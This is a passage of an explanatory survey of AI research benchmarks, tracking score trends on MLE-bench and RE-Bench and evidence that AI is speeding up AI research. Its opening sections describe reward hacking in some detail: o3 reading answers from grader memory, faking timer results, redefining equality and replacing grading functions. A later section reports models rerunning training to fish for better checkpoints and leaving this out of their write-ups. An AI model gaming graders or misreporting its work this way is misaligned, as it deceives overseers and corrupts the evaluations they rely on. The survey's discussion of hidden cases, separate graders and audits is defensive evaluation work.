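An agent can also exploit the program that grades it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives several examples from OpenAI's o3. In one RE-Bench task, the agent must write a fast program that computes running totals on a graphics processor. o3's program instead searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so it appeared to take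 almost no time.

In another run, o3 redefined equality between results so that the grader's comparison always succeeded. On the Rust programming task, it replaced the grading function with one that reported success for every problem.

An early version of o3 used this kind of exploit in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's larger collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench the rate was more than 43 times as high, or roughly 30%, and on one task every run eventually included an exploit. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have drawn the model's attention to it. RE-Bench's tasks were also harder and used different scaffolds.

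METR added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned an exploit in most runs. The human experts had a financial incentive to score highly, but METR knows of only one case of a person doing something similar.

### Are graded scores more exposed than pass-or-fail grades?

A single exploit can distort a graded score more than a pass-or-fail one, because a fake measurement can be arbitrarily good. Suppose an agent scores 0.5 on each of seven speed tasks, and on each task the original program takes 100 seconds and the expert's takes 20. The agent then makes the timer falsely record 0.001 seconds on one task. Its log-ratio score for that task becomes log 100,000 / log 5, or 7.15.

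| Scoring rule | Average without the exploit | Average with it |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio with no upper limit | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| Log-ratio clipped at 3 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Log-ratio capped at 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Pass or fail against the expert | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Without a limit, one fake result makes a mediocre agent look much better than the expert. Clipping scores at 3, as Dong and colleagues recommend, removes most of this inflation. The harmonic mean that SWE-fficiency uses also limits it, since cheating on one of seven tasks can raise the mean by at most a sixth when the agent's other scores are equal.

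Pass-or-fail grading, too, limits how much an exploit can inflate a score, but it makes the exploit harder to notice. Most people would look at the code if they saw a time of 0.001 seconds when the expert needs 20, but a pass gained through an exploit looks like any other pass. METR found o3's exploits on RE-Bench by inspecting runs with unusually high scores. This didn't work on HCAST, where many tasks are pass or fail and no score can exceed 1, so METR had another model read the runs. When Dong and colleagues re-ran Terminal-Bench tasks and recorded the measured quantities, two runs that had passed by reward hacking stood out.

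Searching for extremely high scores catches only exploits that produce them. If the agent had made the timer record 15 seconds, it would have scored a believable 1.18. METR tried both of its detection methods on runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two cases of reward hacking, the model-based method alone found two more, and the search for high scores alone found one.

Even a large exploit can produce a plausible score. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents ten hours to train a small language model to do well on a particular test. Some agents trained on the test questions, and some downloaded the developer's finished version of the model instead of training their own. The finished versions average 51.1%, compared with 23.2% for the best agent, so an agent that made this swap every time would more than double the best score without reaching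 an impossible number.

RE-Bench has a high rate of exploits, but its tasks differ from HCAST's in several ways besides grading, so the rate doesn't show that graded scores encourage cheating. A single exploit can, however, distort an average of graded scores more than an average of pass-or-fail results if the graded scores have no upper limit. A benchmark can avoid most of that risk by clipping scores before averaging them and publishing the raw measurements so that suspicious values remain visible.

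### Hidden cases and separate graders

OWE-Bench, the set of 26 engineering tasks, gives agents some cases to test their work on and grades the work on others. When an agent submits, the benchmark freezes the agent's files and moves them to a separate grader with no internet connection and a clean copy of the checking code. Any changes the agent made to its own copy of that code therefore don't affect the grading.

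Cole and colleagues took 21 tasks and scored the same submissions on both the cases that agents could see and the hidden cases. Scores averaged 18 points higher on the visible cases, on a scale of 0 to 100. Among the models they scored this way, the three strongest averaged 64 on the visible cases and 48 on the hidden ones. On software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

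Much of this gap comes from two tasks that deliberately use hidden cases of another kind, such as machines the agent has no data on, rather than from agents gaming the visible cases. Without those tasks, the gap is 12 points. On five tasks where both sets of cases came from the same source, it was at most 3.1 points. Hidden cases changed the models' scores more than their ranking, which had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking on visible cases. The main exception was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which had a gap of 35 points and ranked eighth, but would have ranked fifth on the visible cases.

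One drawback of hiding the cases is that agents have poorer information when they choose a submission. From eight attempts, Cole and colleagues picked the one that scored highest on the visible cases. Its hidden score was 6.4 points higher than a random attempt's, about half the gain they would have got by picking with the hidden scores. The drawback is fair, because an engineer deploying a program can't see future cases either.

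Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Cole and colleagues have released all their tasks and the agents' runs so that others can check them. Each file contains a marker that developers can use to filter it out of training data, but the marker works only if they use it.

The grader also needs testing. Before accepting a task, Cole and colleagues told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the engineering work, and in some trials gave them the grader's source code. This testing takes effort for every task, but it can find loopholes before they affect any published score.

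### How often do audits disqualify runs?

Many benchmarks now also check finished runs for cheating. *NatureBench* uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for fabricated output, recovered answers, gaming of the test scores and other shortcuts, and voids any run it flags. Its submission rates imply that 34 of 1,080 runs were voided, 13 of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and none by the two Claude Opus agents.

On OWE-Bench, language models read all 2,912 runs, and people checked each finding that counted. The published rates from 2026 vary enormously:

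| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues | Runs with an attempted exploit | 38 of 2,912 (1.3%) |
| Cole and colleagues | Runs that lost a score above zero | 8 of 2,912 (0.3%) |
| *NatureBench* | Runs voided for a shortcut | 34 of 1,080 (3.1%) |
| Dong and colleagues | Terminal-Bench entries removed after flags for cheating | 3 of 64 (4.7%) |
| Prasad and colleagues | Runs judged to be reward hacking | 57.1% |

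The last figure comes from tasks designed to tempt agents, so it doesn't estimate how often they cheat on ordinary benchmarks. An agent's record on one benchmark is also a poor predictor of its record on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had no voided runs on NatureBench but had the highest rate, 76.1%, in the study by Prasad and colleagues.

The low rate on OWE-Bench is partly due to its defences. Several agents tampered with grading files or tried to reconstruct hidden answers, but none of these attempts raised a score. Most of the eight runs that lost their scores had returned stored copies of public example designs. Setting these scores to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and did not change the ranking.

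An audit's results depend on the judge as well as on the agents. The two judges that Prasad and colleagues used agreed on 93.6% of runs overall, but on the coin-flip task one flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%. Neither judge significantly favoured agents from its own model family, which makes NatureBench's use of a Claude model to judge Claude agents somewhat less concerning. For programming tasks, *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that a language-model judge detects clear cases of reward hacking very well, and that hidden tests improve detection only slightly. Hidden tests are still useful because they also expose honest work that fails on new inputs.

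Benchmarks also differ in how they score a disqualified run. Cole and colleagues give it zero, and Rank and colleagues give it the score of the untrained model, so in both cases the agent scores the same as if it had done nothing. A voided run on NatureBench counts as −1 in averages over all tasks and as a failure to match the published result. These penalties remove the reward for cheating, but they also make the score a less direct measure of ability, since an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

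## What do the scores show about the progress of agents?

Agents have improved quickly on both MLE-bench and RE-Bench. Among entries that didn't use leaked answers, the highest medal rate on MLE-bench rose from about 17% in October 2024 to 61% in January 2026 and 71% by November 2026. The best published average on RE-Bench rose from 0.61 to 1.13 in one year. This progress looks much faster on some measures than on others, and researchers disagree about what it implies for agents' ability to do research.

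### MLE-bench since 2024

Chan and colleagues reported a medal rate of 16.9% for o1-preview in the AIDE scaffold, and MLE-bench's public leaderboard lists the same combination at 17.1%. The table shows some of the later record-setting entries and omits the two that OpenAI marks as having used leaked test labels.

| Date | Agent | Main model | Hours per competition | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
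| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 31.6% |
| September 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 36.4% |
| November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 24 | 48.4% |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 59.6% |
| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 61.3% |

In February 2026 another agent, MLEvolve, matched PiEvolve's medal rate in half the time. Disarray, from the same month, has the highest medal rate on the leaderboard at 77.8%, but its entry is flagged for leakage. The four competitions with known leaks account for at most 5.3 points of that rate. Without those points Disarray would still have about 72%, so these leaks can't explain its whole lead. It may have used other leaks, and it also had the advantage of combining four models from three companies.

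The newest result comes from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*. With 24 hours, their agent won medals in 70.7% of the competitions, equal to the best rate they had found in other work. With 48 hours, it won medals in 76.0%. They can describe this as the highest rate reported because they leave out entries that used test scores to choose solutions. They ran the benchmark once with each time limit, so the figures correspond to 53 and 57 medals, and luck in a few competitions could account for much of the difference.

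Other recent figures look similar but measure different things. *ScienceFlow* (August 2026) reports that its agent won a medal in 54 of the 75 competitions (72.0%) in at least one of three runs. This pass@3 figure should be higher than the average rate for a single run. *Praxist* (August 2026) compares only agents that its developers ran themselves on the same hardware, because entries on the public leaderboard come from runs with different conventions. Both used the original set of competitions, as Chen and colleagues did, rather than the corrected second version that OpenAI has promised.

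Progress seems to have slowed. The record rose by about three points a month until January 2026, then by only about one point a month until November. Some slowing is natural, since the remaining competitions are the ones earlier agents found hardest.

| Complexity | Competitions | AIDE with o1-preview, October 2024 | MLEvolve, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22 | 35.9% | 80.3% |
| Medium | 38 | 8.4% | 57.9% |
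| High | 15 | 11.7% | 42.2% |

The medium competitions account for more than half of the overall gain, because there are so many of them and o1-preview won medals in so few. On the 15 high-complexity competitions, four entries from the winter of 2025–26 won exactly six medals in every run, a rate of 40.0%. This suggests that all four agents missed medals in mostly the same competitions, although the totals alone can't prove it. A medal rate of 100% may also be out of reach for reasons that have little to do with engineering, since at least one competition requires a perfect score for any medal.

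### Better models, better scaffolds or more time?

Most entries on the leaderboard differ in several ways at once, so comparing two of them usually can't show what caused the difference in their scores, though a few pairs differ mainly in one way.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Medal rate before | Medal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: GPT-4o to o1-preview | AIDE, 24 hours | 8.6% | 17.1% |
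| Model: o1-preview to o3 with GPT-4.1 | R&D-Agent, 24 hours | 22.4% | 30.2% |
| Scaffold: AIDE to R&D-Agent | o1-preview, 24 hours | 17.1% | 22.4% |
| Scaffold: ML-Master to InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1, 12 hours | 29.3% | 36.4% |
| Scaffold: Famou-Agent to Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 24 hours | 43.6% | 59.6% |
| Time: 12 to 24 hours | PiEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.0% | 61.3% |
| Time: 24 to 48 hours | Pro² Agent | 70.7% | 76.0% |

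New models clearly raise scores. R&D-Agent gained another five points with GPT-5, in half the time it had with o3. But the largest gain in the table comes from a new scaffold. The developers of Famou-Agent raised its medal rate by 16 points in eleven weeks without changing the model, which is more than a third of the whole rise from October 2024 to January 2026. Once a scaffold is good, a newer model may add less. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), citing the leaderboard as of June 2026, lists Famou-Agent 2.0 at 75.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80.3% with Gemini 3 Pro on MLE-bench Lite, the easiest part of the benchmark, a difference of one competition in 22.

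Newer agents also make better use of extra time. In 2024, GPT-4o gained only three points when Chan and colleagues quadrupled its time, whereas PiEvolve gained nine when its time doubled. *ScienceFlow* had earned a medal in 35 competitions by the fourth hour and in another 19 by the end of its runs.

*Pro² Agent* illustrates how a scaffold can help. Most earlier scaffolds write many versions of a program and keep the ones that score best. This one keeps a list of the problems that may be limiting performance, and for each problem a set of possible solutions with a confidence between 0 and 1. It then tests one change at a time. The next test is the one with the highest priority,

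$$\text{priority} = \frac{b}{N+1}$$

where $b$ is the confidence in the solution and $N$ is the number of times the agent has already worked on that problem. A solution with a confidence of 0.8 for a problem it has tried three times gets 0.2, so the agent would first try a solution with a confidence of 0.3 for a new problem. If the change improves the validation score by the amount predicted, the agent keeps it and raises its confidence. Otherwise it undoes the change and lowers it. Chen and colleagues report that on hard competitions their agent reached a medal-winning level within five rounds of such tests, while an earlier agent called MARS typically tried more than 70 versions of its code without consistently doing as well.

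Some of the gain from scaffolds may not carry over to new competitions. Developers have had the same 75 competitions since 2024, and each time they run the benchmark they learn which changes raise the medal rate. The agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* does something similar automatically, saving skills from earlier runs and using them in later ones. On MLE-bench Lite it won medals in 40.9% of competitions in a single pass without saved skills, and in 77.3% over a series of passes with them. The second figure reflects more attempts as well as more skills. An agent that reuses what worked could be very useful to an engineer, but its score isn't comparable with that of an agent that starts each competition without information from earlier runs.

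### RE-Bench: a forecast that came true

At the end of 2024, Binksmith and colleagues asked people to predict what the best RE-Bench average would be a year later. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most of the forecasters worked in AI but had five years of experience or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The median forecast was 1.1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved the best result, averaging 1.13 on five of the seven tasks. That is between 56% and 73% of the estimated ceiling, depending on which five tasks were used.

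The forecasters who predicted 1.2 or more tended to argue that AI companies would optimise heavily for tasks like those in RE-Bench, and that fast feedback makes them easier to improve on. If these reasons are right, agents could improve more on RE-Bench than on research work in general.

Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro if somebody had tested them. Stanford AIMS Lab calculated pass rates on the same seven tasks from METR's run logs, and these rates support Epoch AI's view for Claude but not for GPT-5.2.

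| Model | Pass rate | Published average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (later version) | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| o3 | 0.19 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.38 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.35 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.35 | 1.13 (five tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.97 | – |

Gemini 3 Pro's average score is higher than that of the expert's reference solution, but about two-thirds of its runs failed to reach a lower threshold, the score of an average expert after eight hours. Both figures can be right because published averages often count only the best of several attempts, and this average leaves out two tasks. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Gemini 3 Pro, the average score rose by 85%, while the pass rate almost quadrupled.

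### Why the two measures move at different speeds

When an agent's average score rises steadily, its pass rate rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even when both are calculated from the same runs on the same tasks. This happens, for example, if the scores of the agent's runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a run passes at 0.64, the average of the human runs.

| Average score | Pass rate | Gain in pass rate |
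|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | – |
| 0.4 | 21% | 18 points |
| 0.7 | 58% | 37 points |
| 1.0 | 88% | 31 points |
| 1.3 | 99% | 10 points |
| 1.6 | 99.9% | 1 point |

The agent's average score rises by the same amount, 0.3, with each row, but the pass rates alone would suggest that its progress sped up, peaked and stopped. The pass rate also reaches its limit when the average is 1.3, so it cannot show any improvement beyond that point, while the average can keep rising towards its ceiling of about 1.8.

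The jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is large by either measure. Their pass rates would fit 28 passes in 45 runs and 38 in 39, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. If the bell curve is about right, this change would require the average score to rise by roughly half a point, about as much as the best published average rose in 2025. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it would require a third of a point. Opus 4.6 already passes nearly every run, so only the graded score could show how much better its successors are.

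OpenAI's models don't show the same improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 25% of its runs, a smaller share than GPT-5. With a few dozen runs each, the drop could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat the two Claude models as the trend for the whole field.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), by two of MLE-bench's designers, gives better evidence on this point because it applies two measures to the same runs. It tested 20 models on eight unpublished research tasks. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a second, fixed model writes and runs the code. Each run has 40 hours on one graphics processor. At least two human experts did each task under the same conditions, and the best result became the reference.

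Jaffe and Sherburn's first measure is the final score, on a scale like RE-Bench's. The second, the *compute multiplier*, compares how quickly the model and the expert reach the same score. They take whichever run ended with the lower score and find when the other run first reached that score. If the expert needed all 40 hours and the model matched the expert's result after 20, the multiplier is 2.

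| | Final score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time up to December 2025 | 14.6 months | 14.0 months |
| Doubling time since December 2025 | 14.6 months | 3.0 months |
| Growth over a year at the latest rate | 1.8-fold | 16-fold |

Progress sped up almost fivefold at the end of 2025 by the second measure. The first measure shows no reliable sign of a speedup, although the test could have missed a modest one.

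Diminishing returns may explain part of the difference. Suppose an expert scores 0.50 after one hour, 0.90 after ten and 1.00 after 40. A model that ends at 0.50 after 40 hours has a multiplier of 1/40. If a later model ends at 0.90, its score is 1.8 times as high and its multiplier is ten times as high. Going from 0.90 to 1.00 raises the score by only 11% but quadruples the multiplier. As models approach the expert's level, where the expert's own progress was slow, small gains in the final score produce large gains in the multiplier.

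The multiplier is more useful to someone whose research is limited by computing time, and the final score to someone who wants to know how good a result the agent can produce. The choice of measure also affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, the model's median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and the result would be very different with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

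### Benchmarks with more room left

Scores on several newer benchmarks have more room to rise than the RE-Bench pass rate. These scores can't be compared with one another, because 0 and 1 mean different things on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 | A result from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRS-Bench | Worst result of any agent in the study | Best published result | 0.73 for the improved agent of Foster and colleagues |
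| OWE-Bench | Starting solution | Estimated ceiling | 0.48 for the three strongest models on hidden cases |
| NatureBench | Published result | Twice the published result, or no errors | Median of −0.007 for Claude Opus 4.7 |

The NatureBench score of about 0 is arguably the most impressive of the three, because the model roughly matched a method from a Nature-family journal on a typical task. The AIRS-Bench score of 0.73 is a larger number but falls short of the published results.

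MLS-Bench requires a better method rather than a better result, and a score of 0.5 equals the best human method. 新智元's *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the benchmark's results as discouraging. According to the article, models can beat some human records through trial and error alone, but do much less well when they have to propose a better machine-learning method.

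### What AI companies rely on

AI companies test whether their models could automate research, because a model that can do so may improve faster than people can oversee. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement.

Public benchmarks are becoming less useful for judging whether a model could automate research. A low score on RE-Bench was fairly good evidence that a model could not, but a score near the maximum can't rule out that it could. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covers Claude Opus 4.6, relies substantially on evidence that isn't public, including the company's own suites of research tasks, its monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of staff who use the model.

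METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had also found that people have trouble answering such questions accurately. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed in the end, partly because its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of success indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields.

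The same model passed 97% of its runs on RE-Bench. An agent can therefore reliably match the average expert on seven eight-hour research problems, and the group that built those problems may still consider it unable to do research by itself.

### What the tasks leave out

Part of the explanation is that RE-Bench's tasks are what Epoch AI calls "clean". Each has a clear goal and quick feedback, and the agent rarely has to manage several pieces of work at once. A research team at an AI company, by contrast, works with millions of lines of code and often has to decide what to measure before it can improve anything.

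Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much feedback matters by altering four tasks to hide the validation scores and the rule for calculating them from the models. The compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, since the experts they were compared with had seen the scores. Still, both multipliers fell by more than half, as one would expect if much of the models' performance depends on clear feedback.

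The same study looked for new ideas. A language model with web access sorted 540 submissions by whether they used an existing recipe, combined existing parts, changed the structure of a part, or contained a part that doesn't exist in the literature. None fell into the last group, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions didn't either, which weakens the evidence against the models. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined existing parts and 8% changed the structure of a part. Forty hours on a single processor may be too little for an invention, or the tasks may not need one.

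*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI evaluation in which an agent must make a discovery comparable to one in a recent paper it has never seen. The recent paper introduced a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each received 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

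Neither Sol nor Fable came close to matching the paper's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but the method also made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable's method didn't help at all. Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

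GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the paper in training and got the highest score by copying part of its method, but still did worse than the paper. Fable 5 also failed to match the paper's result, even when Owen and Bye gave it the full text. Agents therefore seem to struggle to carry out difficult ideas as well as to come up with them.

Jaffe and Sherburn saw a milder form of the same weakness. The best human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. An agent that doesn't check loses little on MLE-bench, because the hidden test set decides the score, but in research someone has to notice when a result is only noise.

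InnovationEval so far covers a single discovery, and a published paper is a demanding standard. Many human projects fail and are never published, so a typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen far short of that standard. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast and say that models from a year earlier would have scored far lower.

METR has found similar limits in tasks that depend on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they continued to improve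 quickly on longer tasks whose results a program can check.

### Evidence that AI is already speeding up research

There is also good evidence for a more dramatic reading. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a METR study of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The METR team spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

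The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could instead reflect one sudden jump, with no other change in speed. The case for a lasting acceleration is much stronger with the company's internal models. Outsiders can't check all of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

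If progress has doubled, the help that researchers get from AI must be much larger than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power. If these contribute growth rates of $g_s$ and $g_c$, and only the first speeds up, then doubling the total requires the first to grow by a factor of

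$$\frac{2(g_s+g_c)-g_c}{g_s} = 2+\frac{g_c}{g_s}$$

This factor is 2.5 to 3 if computing power contributes at least half as much as better methods and at most the same amount. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour.

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a factor of four to nine, which she then raises to about ten because discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. The agreement between these figures offers only limited support for them, because METR doubts such self-reports and the model is simple. Cotra also stresses that her figure is very uncertain.

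These findings are compatible with the poor results on InnovationEval. An agent that can't complete a research project alone may still save its users a lot of time if people choose the problems and check the results while agents write the code and run the experiments. METR made this point in its review of Anthropic's February report, criticising the report for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

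Scores on MLE-bench and RE-Bench are more relevant to agents that help researchers than to full automation, because the tasks resemble work a researcher would hand over. The researcher can supply the clear goal and measure of success that the benchmarks provide. The time saved depends on how much of the work can be set up this way and on how long people spend checking the results.

The evidence for acceleration also shares a weakness with the benchmarks. According to Cotra, METR's published estimate uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Lorica notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI analyzed public results and found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer and companies can train on that feedback. It found none on WeirdML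 V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without outside tools. But it had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so a change in speed would have been hard to detect.
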